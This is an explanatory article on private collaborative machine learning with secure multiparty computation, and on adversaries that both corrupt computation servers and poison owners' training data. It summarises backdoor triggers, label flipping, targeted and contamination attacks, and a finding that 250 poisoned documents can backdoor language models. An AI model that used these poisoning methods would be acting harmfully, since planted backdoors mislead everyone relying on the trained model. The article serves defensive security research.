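# Adversaries That Both Corrupt Servers and Poison Training Data in Private Collaborative Learning

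## Who takes part in private collaborative training, and what can an adversary control?

In private collaborative learning, several organisations train one machine learning model on all their data without showing that data to one another. Hospitals are the standard example. A single hospital has too few patients with a rare disease to train a reliable model, and privacy laws such as the European GDPR and the American HIPAA limit what hospitals may send each other. Banks that want a joint model of credit risk have much the same problem.

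One solution is secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs while revealing only its output. When the function is a training algorithm, the participants are m data owners, who each contribute a private dataset, and N computation servers, which do the training. An organisation can be both, but MPC slows down badly as more parties join, so designers usually have many owners hand their data to a small, fixed set of servers. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) uses this arrangement, known as secure outsourced computation, with two, three or four servers.

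### A training run from start to finish

Magara, Havemann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation*, used this approach to train CellCnn, a small neural network for finding rare cells associated with a disease. Each hospital splits every measurement into two random-looking numbers, sends one to each of two servers, and can then go offline. The two servers carry out ordinary training on the pieces, repeatedly computing the network's predictions, comparing them with the true labels and adjusting the weights. The weights and all intermediate results also stay in pieces. A third server, the helper, supplies random numbers the other two need for multiplication and has no access to the data.

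Twenty passes over the training data took about 1,200 seconds on a fast local network. On groups of cells from people with and without cytomegalovirus infection, the privately trained model reached 72.7% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for CellCnn trained without privacy protection. Counted per donor, the figures were 68.1% and 71.6%. Each test set had only six donors, so these differences are weak evidence that either model is more accurate.

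In the design that Chaudhari and colleagues assume, the servers keep the trained model split into shares among themselves rather than combining the shares and publishing it. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant in which the training servers keep nothing after training, and a separate group, the model owners, holds the shares and runs the prediction service.

A client with a query, such as a new patient's measurements, splits it into shares just as the hospitals split their data. The parties that hold the model compute a prediction on the shares, each returns its share of the answer, and the client adds them up. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) reduced prediction time to under 10 milliseconds per query on average for a model that predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to a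 protein. They processed queries in large batches and treated the model's weights as public, so most of the arithmetic took less computation than it would with secret weights.

### Computing on shares

Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking pieces, called shares, so that too few of them reveal nothing about it. Suppose an owner splits the number 42 among three servers, with all arithmetic modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count. The owner draws 17 and 90 at random, then picks 35 as the third share because 17 + 90 + 35 = 142, which ends in 42. Each server gets one share. Pooling 17 and 90 reveals nothing about the secret, since every possible secret from 0 to 99 fits exactly one value of the missing share. Adding all three shares modulo 100 recovers 42. Real systems use a much larger modulus, typically 2^64, and store fractions as scaled integers. Pentyala and colleagues,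 for example, multiply by 2^16, so 1.5 becomes 98,304.

The servers can add shared numbers without communicating. Suppose another owner shares the number 25 as 50, 44 and 31, which sum to 125. Each server adds the two shares it holds, and the results are 67, 34 and 66 modulo 100. These are a valid sharing of 42 + 25 = 67, because they sum to 167. The servers can also multiply a shared number by a public constant without communicating, since each server multiplies its own share.

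Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. The product (17 + 90 + 35) × (50 + 44 + 31) expands into nine terms. Each server can compute one of them alone (17 × 50, 90 × 44 and 35 × 31). Those three add up to 95 modulo 100, but the correct answer is 50, because 42 × 25 = 1,050. The other six terms, such as 17 × 44, combine numbers held by different servers, and no server can send its share to another without weakening the secret.

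The usual way out is a trick that Donald Beaver published in 1991. Before the computation, a helper shares two random numbers a and b among the servers, together with their product c. To multiply x by y, the servers jointly reveal d = x − a and e = y − b. These differences give nothing away, because a and b are random and no server knows them. The product is then

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e,

and since d and e are now public, each server can work out its share of the right-hand side alone. With a = 13 and b = 71, c is 23, d is 29 and e is 54. The formula gives 23 + 2,059 + 702 + 1,566 = 4,350, which ends in 50 as it should.

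So every multiplication of two secrets requires a round of messages, although servers can batch many multiplications into one round. Comparisons require even more communication, and a neural network constantly has to check whether a number is negative, which a server cannot determine from its own share. Pentyala and colleagues estimate the running time as the computation time, plus the number of rounds times the network delay, plus the data sent divided by the bandwidth. When Magara and colleagues cut their network from 5 gigabits per second to 1, training time rose from about 1,200 to about 2,700 seconds. Taubert, Skuta and Lorünser (2026), in *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning*, also point out that n servers need n times the machines for a job that one could do.

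The scheme with 17, 90 and 35 needs all three shares, so a single server that crashes or refuses to cooperate can block the recovery of the secret. Threshold schemes avoid this problem. In Adi Shamir's version, the owner hides the secret in a random polynomial of degree T and gives each server one point on the curve. Any T + 1 points determine the polynomial and hence the secret, while T points are consistent with every possible secret.

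### What a corrupt server can do

An adversary that corrupts servers can see and combine all the information available to those servers. It can corrupt at most T servers.

A semi-honest server follows the protocol but tries to learn from its shares and the messages it receives. This could be a curious administrator's server, or one whose memory an intruder copies without changing anything. A malicious server may deviate from the protocol in any way. Suppose the server holding 35 reports 36 when the three servers recover the secret. The others then compute the wrong secret, 43, and cannot tell from the 36 alone that it is false. Protocols that withstand malicious servers therefore include extra checks, which add substantial overhead. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) measured a range of MPC protocols and say that few real applications use MPC partly because its overhead is high, especially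 with malicious servers.

Security depends on how many servers are corrupt as well as on how they behave. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes protocols that need an honest majority, where the number of corrupt servers T is below half the total N, from protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority, where T can be as high as N − 1. Honest-majority protocols are often much faster, but a two-server system has no honest majority if either server is corrupt. Magara and colleagues use three parties and assume that at most one is corrupt, and that it is only semi-honest.

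Most of this work, including that of Chaudhari and colleagues, also assumes static corruption, in which the adversary picks its servers before the protocol starts and keeps the same ones throughout. An adaptive adversary could watch the run before deciding which server to break into. That is closer to how a hacker operates and harder to defend against.

Finally, a malicious server can stop taking part. Under *security with abort*, cheating cannot make honest parties accept a wrong output, but it can end the computation, possibly after the adversary has obtained the result and before anyone else has. Lycklama and colleagues require only this guarantee for training and prediction, and describe it as common in practical systems. *Fairness* is a stronger guarantee that either everyone gets the output or nobody does. According to *Tetrad* (2021), a framework for four servers, fairness gives the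 adversary a reason not to cheat, because an abort then wastes its own resources too. *Guaranteed output delivery* is stronger still, and ensures that the honest parties get the correct output whatever the adversary does. *SWIFT* (2020), a framework for three and four servers, argues for it on the grounds that owners and clients who depend on outsourced servers gain nothing from a protocol that a single cheating server can halt. However, as *Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement* notes, no general-purpose protocol can guarantee either fairness or output delivery without an honest majority.

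The word "robustness" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In *SWIFT* and *Tetrad*, it means guaranteed output delivery. In work on poisoning, it means that a model still predicts correctly after training on some bad data. A protocol can easily guarantee output delivery and still produce a model that is not robust to poisoning.

### The real world and the ideal world

Cryptographers define security by comparing a real protocol with an ideal world, because a list of everything that must not happen might leave something out. In the ideal world, the owners send their data to a trusted party that nobody can corrupt, called the ideal functionality. It runs the training algorithm and hands each server a share of the finished model. A corrupt server there receives no messages from other servers and has no computation to interfere with. The real protocol is secure if an adversary can do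 no more harm in it than in the ideal world. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* describes running such a protocol as "just as good" as the ideal process.

To prove this, cryptographers construct a simulator, an algorithm that attacks the ideal world and so has only the information that the corrupt servers are entitled to. The simulator must produce a fake record of the protocol, with all the shares and messages those servers would have seen. If nobody can tell the fake from a real record, then the real record gives the servers no information beyond what they are entitled to. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) calls simulation one of the most fundamental notions in cryptography, and says newcomers often find it difficult.

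In the multiplication above, a semi-honest server sees its own shares and the two revealed differences, 29 and 54. A simulator that knows neither 42 nor 25 can replace these values with random numbers between 0 and 99. Because a and b were random, the real differences were equally likely to be any pair of numbers in that range, so the fake record has exactly the same distribution as the real one.

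Chaudhari and colleagues state the general condition as

IDEAL[Z, S, F, λ] ≈ REAL[Z, A, π, λ].

The right side describes the real world, where an adversary A corrupts up to T servers during the protocol π. The left side describes the ideal world, where the simulator S interacts with the ideal functionality F. The environment Z represents everything outside the protocol. It supplies the inputs, receives the results and tries to distinguish the two worlds. The security parameter λ sets the strength of the cryptography, for instance the length of keys, and ≈ means that the two sides are indistinguishable. Security requires that every adversary have a simulator for which this holds. Security with abort uses the same definition, except that the adversary in the ideal world may tell the trusted party to withhold the output.

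The comparison covers the computation but not its inputs. If a hospital labels its sick patients as healthy, the trusted party trains on those labels, and a perfectly secure protocol must do the same. The comparison also doesn't cover what the finished model may reveal about its training data, so Magara and colleagues place that outside their threat model.

### What poisoned data can do

In data poisoning, an adversary submits manipulated training data to change what the model does. A poisoned owner is a data owner whose contribution the adversary chooses, and t of the m owners are poisoned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

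The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything, which the taxonomy calls availability poisoning. The simplest method is label flipping, where the attacker gives some training examples wrong labels but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to behave normally except on inputs that contain a trigger. The attacker adds a small pattern, which serves as the trigger, to some training images and labels them all as one target class, so that the model learns to assign any image with the pattern to that class.

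Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran both attacks on the same data. Their trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the corner of the image. The results below are for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on 8,000 images of handwritten digits.

| Training data | Accuracy on clean test images | Triggered images sent to the target class |
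|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.05% | – |
| 5% flipped labels | 87.65% | – |
| 20% flipped labels | 83.00% | – |
| 5% with backdoor | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| 20% with backdoor | 89.80% | 98.84% |

Anyone who monitors accuracy has a fair chance of noticing the flipped labels but won't detect the backdoor, which worked between 96.67% and 100% of the time across two image datasets and three kinds of classifier. Random forests were among the easiest to backdoor, even though flipped labels barely affected them. The exact figures may not carry over to other settings because the models were small and the trigger was conspicuous. However, a poison rate of 5% is realistic here, since one poisoned owner among twenty controls that share of the data if all the datasets are the same size.

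In a targeted attack, the attacker picks particular inputs in advance, perhaps one patient's scan or one piece of malware, and tries to change the model's prediction for those alone, without needing a trigger. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested this on 100 photographs of planes, aiming for each of nine wrong labels in turn. The attacker knew the training data and the training method, and could make imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images but could not change their labels. The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, though success depended a good deal on the input. They worked in every trial for 58.67% of the combinations of photograph and wrong label, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them.

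Percentages can also be a misleading measure of how much poison an attacker needs. In the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

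In model poisoning, the attacker submits a manipulated model or model update. This gives the attacker more freedom than data poisoning does, because they can choose the parameters directly rather than influence them through training data. Most known attacks of this kind target federated learning, where participants train locally and send model updates to a server that combines them. Model poisoning is also possible in any other design where data owners submit trained models instead of datasets.

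### Two ways in

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The incidents they list mostly involve systems that kept learning from what the public sent them, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and Gmail's spam filter. In collaborative training, every data owner has that control from the start.

An adversary can therefore corrupt servers or poison training data. As long as it corrupts no more than T servers, the security proof limits what it can learn and change through them. The cryptography does not block poisoned data, because a poisoned owner splits its dataset into shares exactly as the protocol prescribes, and to each server the shares of a backdoored image look as random as those of a clean one. Chaudhari and colleagues consider an adversary that does both at once, corrupting up to T of the N servers and poisoning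 up to t of the m owners.

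## Why did earlier frameworks assume clean data, and what does one poisoned owner do to them?

Secure multiparty computation guarantees the right answer for whatever inputs the participants submit. Suppose five hospitals want the average of one number each, and four of them submit 10, 12, 11 and 9. The fifth hospital's true number is 10, which would make the average 10.4, but it submits 100. The protocol returns 28.4, which is the correct average of the submitted numbers, so the guarantee still holds. The other hospitals cannot tell from 28.4 whether anyone lied, or who did.

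Cryptographers call it input substitution when a party submits false data. Their definition of security permits this, because the trusted party in the ideal world would accept the same false data. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) describes a framework in which two servers train on the data of many owners. Its ideal functionality stores whatever each owner uploads, then computes the agreed function of the stored data without checking it first.

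The definition does limit a dishonest party's choice of input. In the ideal world, each hospital submits its number without seeing the others', so the fifth hospital can submit 100 but not "twice whatever the second hospital submitted". A protocol secure against malicious parties must prevent this too.

### Reasons for leaving poisoning out

*Helen* (Zheng, Popa and colleagues, 2019) gives the most direct reason for assuming clean data. The system lets a few organisations, such as banks looking for money laundering, train a linear model together. The paper puts poisoning out of scope because "there is no way to ensure that a party provides true data". A protocol can check relations between numbers, such as whether someone multiplied two secrets correctly, but no calculation on the submitted numbers alone can establish whether a patient really had the blood pressure that a hospital reports.

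Secret sharing also makes poisoned data harder to spot. In ordinary training, an engineer can look through the data and may notice a hundred images with the same odd white pixel and the same label. As Chaudhari and colleagues point out, servers that hold only shares cannot easily do this. Any check therefore has to run on the shares, and someone has to think of it beforehand.

There is also a good case for treating poisoning as a separate problem. General-purpose MPC can compute any function, so the participants can choose one that tolerates bad data. If the five hospitals agree on the median instead of the average, the protocol returns 10 when the fifth hospital is honest and 11 when it submits 100 or a million. The cryptography and its security proof can stay the same. Cryptographers can therefore work on computing functions privately and efficiently while machine learning researchers work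 out which training functions withstand poisoning, and each group can use the other's results.

Poisoned data would do the same damage if a perfectly trustworthy institution collected everything in the clear and trained the model itself, so it seems odd to count that damage against the protocol. A security definition that required a good model would also have to define "good", which depends on the application, whereas "computes the agreed function correctly" means the same thing for a tumour classifier and a credit score.

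The argument is weakest on computation time. An average takes almost no time to compute on shares, but a median requires slow comparisons. Designers already change the training function to suit the cryptography. Mohassel and Zhang, for example, replaced the logistic function, a standard component of classifiers, with a cruder one made of straight lines because the original was too slow to compute on shares. A defence that sorts the data or trains a second model may be too slow to use, and one that relies on a person looking at the data is unavailable. So the choice of function depends on the protocol more than the argument suggests. The argument also holds only if corrupt servers and poisoned owners gain nothing by cooperating, which would need its own proof.

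### What the earlier threat models allowed

Chaudhari and colleagues write that existing threat models assume the adversary does not control the owners' datasets. The assumptions in the original papers vary more than this.

Mohassel and Zhang let the adversary corrupt one of the two servers together with any number of data owners. For example, an adversary that controls owners 1 and 2 and one server must learn nothing about owner 3's data beyond what the trained model reveals. However, this adversary is only semi-honest, so the corrupt owners pool what they know but do not tamper with their data to spoil the model.

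*SecureML* also has a faster variant in which the owners help generate the random numbers for multiplication. For that variant, Mohassel and Zhang have to assume that an attacker corrupts either a server or some of the owners, never both. In the multiplication trick described earlier, the servers reveal the difference d = x − a, so a server that learned a from a colluding owner could work out the secret x.

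*ABY3* (Mohassel and Rindal, 2018) moved to three servers, which train regression models and neural networks on data that owners split among the servers. *FALCON* (Wagh, Tople and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the frameworks that cover both semi-honest and malicious adversaries. Falcon also uses three servers, one of which may be semi-honest or malicious. Its stated threat model covers these servers and does not mention corrupt owners. The paper assumes that owners "provide consistent shares" and places "model poisoning attacks" out of scope. It uses that phrase even though owners submit data rather than models.

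Falcon assumes that data owners send consistent shares, which does not guarantee that their data is honest. An owner splits each number into three pieces and gives every server two of them. For the number 42, split into 17, 90 and 35, one server gets 17 and 90, the next gets 90 and 35, and the last gets 35 and 17. Because two servers hold each piece, the servers can detect when one of them alters a piece. A dishonest owner could send 90 to one server and 91 to another, and the servers would then disagree about the number. Falcon assumes that owners do not do this, but an owner who correctly splits a false number still meets that assumption.

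The exclusion matters in Falcon's motivating example, a classifier that detects images of child abuse, for which Facebook, Google and Microsoft would run the three servers. Wagh and colleagues argue that the law would deter these companies from colluding, but that argument does not extend to everyone who might supply training images. Someone who wanted certain images to get past the filter would have a motive to plant a backdoor.

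Helen's adversary is the strongest of these. Every organisation is both a data owner and a computation server, and Helen has to protect each one even if all the others are malicious and conspire against it. It was designed this way because the two North American banks that suggested the money-laundering application had told Zheng and colleagues that they were not comfortable relying on their competitors' good behaviour.

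Helen does this by holding each party to a single input. Training proceeds in rounds, and in every round each party combines the current joint model with two summaries of its own data. If X is the table of its records and y the list of outcomes, the summaries are

A = (XᵀX + ρI)⁻¹ and b = Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix and ρ is a public constant. Before training starts, each party broadcasts its summaries in encrypted form. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the party knows the encrypted values and that A and b fit together as the formulas require. In each round the party then proves that it used these same summaries.

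Without such proofs, a party could switch datasets between rounds, or mix in encrypted inputs copied from someone else, and so steer the result towards revealing another party's data. The proofs prevent this, but each party can still choose any X and y at the start. A bank can invent all its transactions, as long as it uses the same ones in every round.

Saying that these frameworks assume clean data is therefore slightly misleading. Helen's security theorem holds whatever datasets the malicious parties choose. The honest parties' data stay private except for what the model reveals, and any model the protocol delivers is the correct result of training on the committed data. Zheng and colleagues don't guarantee that the model is any good, but they mention that the parties could add constraints before, during or after training to make poisoning harder.

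### Early work on dishonest data owners

A few researchers were already studying what a dishonest owner could do to a jointly trained model. In *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018) studied how much harm an adversary can guarantee against any learning protocol. Their adversary poisons t of the m owners (the paper uses k for t), and a number p between 0 and 1 limits how far each poisoned owner's data may stray statistically from honest data. With p = 0.1, a poisoned owner could replace roughly a tenth of its examples. With p = 1, it can submit anything, which matches the usual notion of a corrupt party in MPC.

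Such an adversary can provably increase the probability that training yields a bad model, or the average error on one chosen test input, by an amount at least proportional to p·t/m, as long as these failures already occur some fixed fraction of the time without an attack.

In the proof's attack, each time a poisoned owner has to submit an example, it draws one from the honest distribution, simulates the rest of the training and measures the resulting loss, a number s between 0 and 1. It submits the example with probability s and otherwise draws again. This makes examples that lead to high loss more likely, but the adversary never has to fabricate one. If the honest data contain no wrong labels, neither do the poisoned data, so a check that looks at one example at a time would find nothing wrong.

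The guaranteed harm can be small, however. In the informal version of the theorem, the expected loss rises from μ to about μ + q·ν/2, where ν is the variance of the loss and q = p·t/m. If a model gets a certain input wrong 10% of the time (so ν = 0.09) and an adversary fully controls one owner in twenty (so q = 0.05), the error rate rises from 10% to about 10.2%.

This lower bound applies to every learning protocol in that setting, including those with defences, so no choice of training function can eliminate poisoning there. Real attacks on undefended training do far more damage. The bound does not carry over directly to owners who upload secret shares, because the attacker in the proof uses examples that others have already submitted, which secret sharing would hide.

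*Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019) studies a setting closer to that of the hospitals and banks. Up to about twenty organisations send their data to a central server, which trains a joint model. The paper assumes the server is entirely trustworthy, for instance because it runs on a secure processor that keeps the data encrypted in memory. The server also trains a local model on each organisation's data alone, and it releases the joint model only to organisations whose local model performs worse. This rule should discourage organisations from submitting junk data.

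In a contamination attack, the adversary trains the model to make a false link between an attribute and a label. Hayes and Ohrimenko give the example of a bank that links a particular race or gender to rejected mortgage applications. Other banks that use the joint model then turn away customers of that race or gender, who may go to the malicious bank. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger at prediction time, because the attribute occurs naturally in the victims' data.

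The attacker starts with records that already have the desired label and changes only the attribute. If it needs more records, it takes some with other labels and changes both. The experiments had ten owners, and the attacker contaminated up to a tenth of the training data, which is all that one owner holds. The figures below show how often the model assigned the attacker's label to validation records with the attribute. They are averages over 50 runs with 5% of the training records contaminated, or half of one owner's data.

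| Prediction task | False link | Without attack | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education level | Black people to low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit card default | Single men to default | 11% | 23% |
| Topic of a news post | The word "Computer" to baseball | 0% | 37% |
| Topic of a news post | The word "BMW" to baseball | 0% | 38% |

The joint model still outperformed the local models on validation data, so the server would have released it to everyone. Hayes and Ohrimenko also tried simple checks, such as comparing the owners' attribute distributions or leaving out one owner at a time, but found none dependable.

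Changing the training procedure worked better. A second network learns to guess from the main model's predictions which owner a record came from, while the main model learns to make that guess as hard as possible. A pattern that occurs in only one owner's data helps identify that owner, so the main model learns to ignore it. On the education task, this reduced the false link to about the level of a model trained without the attacker's data.

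This result supports the argument for separating the two problems. The attack worked even though the server was honest and saw all the data, and a different training function largely stopped it. But the experiments ran on unencrypted data, and training a second network on shares would add many multiplications and comparisons. Hayes and Ohrimenko acknowledge that the method may also suppress real differences between owners. For example, if one hospital treats a disease that the others rarely see, the patterns in its data about that disease also identify the hospital, so the method may suppress them. In one test where each owner held the records of a different occupational group, however, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%.

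By 2020, *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* had named data poisoning as a threat to private training and proposed a distributed framework meant to provide both privacy and robustness.

### One poisoned owner against undefended training

Chaudhari and colleagues measured how poisoning affects ordinary MPC training, in which the owners share their datasets and the servers train one model on all the data. Their simplest task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s with logistic regression, using MNIST digit images divided among 20 owners.

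In the backdoor attack, a single poisoned owner added 100 images of the digit 1, each with the top left pixel turned white and the label changed to 7. The trained model then classified all 100 of the attacker's target images as 7s.

It may seem surprising that nineteen honest owners cannot outweigh one dishonest one. The formula for training logistic regression explains it. For each image, training changes the weight of pixel j by

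−α(q − y)x_j,

where α is the step size, x_j is the brightness of the pixel, y is the label (1 for a seven and 0 for a one) and q is the model's current estimate of the probability that the image shows a seven. In ordinary MNIST images the corner pixel is black, so x_j is 0 and the honest images do not change its weight at all. The poisoned images have x_j = 1 and y = 1, so each of them pushes the weight up. This continues until a white corner counts for more than everything in the picture that looks like a 1. More honest owners would slow the process down, but their data contain nothing that would reverse it.

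Stronger cryptography makes no difference to the attack either. Chaudhari and colleagues ran it on four MPC protocols, with two, three and four servers, and got similar results. With three servers, a pass over the training data took 2.63 seconds under a semi-honest protocol and 32.54 seconds under one secure against malicious servers. The slower protocol protects against a server that deviates from the protocol, but it still trains the same model on the same poisoned data.

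In the targeted attacks, the poisoned owner submitted 100 test images as training data with wrong labels. Chaudhari and colleagues chose either images that another model had classified correctly with high confidence, which should be hard to poison, or images that it had classified with low confidence. The attack succeeded on 98% of the high-confidence images and 94% of the low-confidence ones.

The attacker had a considerable advantage in reaching these rates, because the poisoned owner has the exact images it wants the model to misclassify and can label them as it likes. In the attacks by Xu and colleagues, which succeeded about 79% of the time, the attacker could not change any labels. To cause a misdiagnosis this way, a hospital would need the patient's scan before training began.

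Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten categories, using a neural network with three hidden layers. There were only ten owners this time, so the poisoned owner held a larger share of the data. The backdoor was meant to make the network classify T-shirts as trousers.

| Task and protocol | Backdoor success | Accuracy with backdoor | Targeted success (confident / uncertain images) | Accuracy under targeted attack |
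|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7, three servers | 100% | about 98.98% | 98% / 94% | about 10 / 5 points lower |
| Fashion, three servers, semi-honest | 100% | 84.07% | 100% / 100% | 82.27% |
| Fashion, four servers, malicious | 100% | 84.12% | 100% / 100% | 82.34% |

They also attacked models trained on all ten MNIST digits and report a similarly large gap between undefended training and their defended system. With one poisoned owner among twenty, they report general success rates of 100% for the backdoor and more than 83% for targeted attacks. The 83% is lower than either result for digits 1 and 7, so targeted attacks were evidently somewhat less successful in some of the other experiments.

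### Would anyone notice?

Chaudhari and colleagues say that monitoring standard accuracy metrics cannot detect these attacks. This is true of the backdoor, since accuracy on clean digits stayed at around 98.98% even with ten poisoned owners. That agrees with what Khan and Abusaqer found for a larger trigger.

The claim is much harder to accept for the targeted attacks on digits. Telling 1s from 7s is easy, so most engineers would be suspicious of a model that got only 89% right instead of the expected 99% or so. Even a five-point drop would mean several times as many errors.

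Part of the drop may come from the 100 target images themselves, if they counted towards the test accuracy. MNIST has only 2,163 test images of these two digits, so getting 98 of the targets wrong would lower accuracy by about 4.5 points even if the model treated every other image as before. That would account for most of the drop with uncertain images, but only about half of the drop with confident ones. The rest probably comes from errors on other images. A typical 1 has no special pixel for the attacker to exploit, so the model can only learn to call it a 7 by changing weights that other 1s depend on too.

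On the clothing data, the targeted attacks were much less noticeable. They left accuracy about 1.8 points below the backdoored model's, and the targets themselves could account for one of those points, since the test set has 10,000 images. A gap this small is easy to miss because nobody has trained a clean joint model to show what the accuracy should be.

Each owner can compare the joint model with one trained on its own data. Chaudhari and colleagues report that a single owner's model is 71.68% accurate on the clothing data. The poisoned joint model, at 82.27%, is still more than ten points better, so it would pass the release rule that Hayes and Ohrimenko used. An attacker who wanted the model to misclassify a single patient's scan, rather than a hundred images, would presumably lower its accuracy even less.

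## How is an adversary that controls both servers and datasets defined?

None of the protocols in these experiments failed by the usual cryptographic standard. A definition that counts a backdoored model as a security failure has to include whoever planted the backdoor. Chaudhari and colleagues proposed such a definition in 2022 and published it at an IEEE conference in February 2023. They define one adversary for the servers and another for the datasets, then give both sets of powers to a single attacker.

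### One attacker with two budgets

The server adversary can be semi-honest or malicious and corrupts at most T of the N servers, where T < N. The poisoning adversary chooses the datasets of at most t of the m owners, where t < m. It can coordinate these datasets, for instance by putting the same backdoor trigger in each one.

The combined adversary corrupts servers and poisons datasets. T and t are separate budgets, so an adversary that corrupts no servers cannot poison extra owners' datasets instead. Chaudhari and colleagues use "semi-honest" and "malicious" only to describe how the adversary runs its servers, so an adversary whose server follows every step of the protocol may still submit a dataset full of backdoored images.

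Some related work defines a separate attacker for each guarantee. *Armadillo* (2025) is a protocol for secure aggregation, in which a server adds up many clients' model updates without seeing any single one. Its robustness guarantee covers malicious clients but assumes that the server follows the protocol and does not collude with them. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) lists separate requirements for malicious servers and malicious clients. A malicious server must not be able to forge the result undetected, and a group of malicious clients must not be able to compromise it if enough other clients are honest. A protocol could meet both requirements and still fail when the server and some clients collude.

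*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen earlier federated learning frameworks. It lists eight as allowing for both malicious servers and malicious clients, and six as allowing for malicious clients only. Finding out whether one attacker may control both at once requires a closer look at the paper for each of those eight.

### The training functionality

The trusted party in the ideal world is a functionality called F_pTrain. Each owner i sends it shares of a dataset D_i and of an auxiliary input a_i. It computes

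O = f(D₁, …, D_m, a₁, …, a_m),

where f is the training algorithm, and sends each server its share of the output O.

In ordinary MPC training, D_i is the owner's training data, the auxiliary input a_i is empty, and f returns one trained model. In SafeNet, owners train their own models and the servers take a vote among them. Here a_i is the owner's trained model, D_i is a small set of examples for testing all the owners' models, and f returns all the models with a list of bits marking which ones passed the test. Because F_pTrain accepts any a_i, a poisoned owner can submit any weights, so the definition covers model poisoning as well as data poisoning.

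### The two requirements

A training protocol is secure against the combined adversary if it securely realises F_pTrain, as judged by comparing the real and ideal worlds, and the model it trains has poisoning robustness. Chaudhari and colleagues define poisoning robustness as predicting new samples correctly with high probability even when the adversary has poisoned the datasets of up to t owners.

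Undefended MPC training meets the first requirement but fails the second, even with t = 1. A single company that collected all the data in the clear and trained a poisoning-resistant model would meet only the second.

Together, the requirements limit what the attacker can do with both powers at once. If a corrupt server could make the model fail noticeably more often in the real protocol than in the ideal world, the environment could test the model on an example and use the result to tell the two worlds apart. The first requirement rules this out, so the model fails about as often as in the ideal world. In that world, the attacker can influence the model only through what its t owners submit, and the second requirement limits that damage.

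Chaudhari and colleagues leave this step implicit. It works only if robustness holds for every input the poisoned owners might submit, because the attacker can choose those inputs using anything the servers it controls have seen.

### An example with twenty hospitals

Suppose twenty hospitals train a model on three servers, with t = 3 and T = 1. Before the run, the attacker picks three hospitals and one server. There are 1,140 × 3 = 3,420 possible choices, and the protocol has to be secure for all of them because the honest parties don't know which choice the attacker made.

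The attacker sees everything at its three hospitals and every share and message at its server. Each server holds two of the three pieces of every number, so the attacker has two pieces of every measurement from the other seventeen hospitals, which reveal nothing without the third. After training, it also has its server's share of the model, which is not enough to reconstruct the model.

The adversary chooses the entire content of three datasets, or 15% of the training data if all hospitals contribute equally. In SafeNet, it chooses three of the twenty models and three of the twenty test sets. It can wait until the honest hospitals' shares reach its server before deciding what to submit, but those shares look random, so they don't help it tailor the poison.

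The adversary can't read or change the honest hospitals' data. If its server is malicious, it can send false messages. A protocol secure against malicious servers prevents these messages from producing a wrong model, although they may stop the run. The second requirement is then that predictions are correct with high probability. For SafeNet's vote, the proof assumes that each honest model is wrong on fewer than about 41% of new samples and that the models' errors are independent.

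The definition excludes an attacker who controls four hospitals and no server. It also excludes an attacker who controls two servers and no hospitals. That attacker could read everyone's data, because two servers together hold all three pieces of every number.

### What the definition excludes

The definition assumes static corruption of servers, as does most work in this area. This restriction hardly matters for data owners, because an attacker that breaks into a hospital after the upload can steal its data but can no longer change what the model learns from it. Mahloujifar and colleagues also assume that the adversary chooses which data owners to corrupt at the beginning, and they leave the adaptive case to future work.

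The restriction matters more for servers, because they keep their shares of the model for as long as the prediction service runs. An attacker might break into one server in March and another in June, and end up with the shares of both without ever controlling two servers at once. Cryptographers have methods for this case that regularly replace the servers' shares with fresh ones, but the definition does not require them.

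Chaudhari and colleagues also assume that poisoned owners do not interfere with the protocol after sharing their data. This assumption suits outsourced computation, where owners upload their data and leave, but would not suit the faster variant of *SecureML*, where owners help generate random numbers, or federated learning, where they send an update every round.

They also assume that poisoned owners do not influence honest ones. However, honest owners can still fail in the same way if they rely on the same outside source. In one version of SafeNet, every owner starts from the same public pre-trained model and retrains only its last layers. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the guarantees then depend on nobody having tampered with that model. If somebody has, all twenty hospitals may submit models with the same backdoor even though the attacker controls none of them. Something similar could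 happen if many hospitals added the same poisoned public dataset to their own records.

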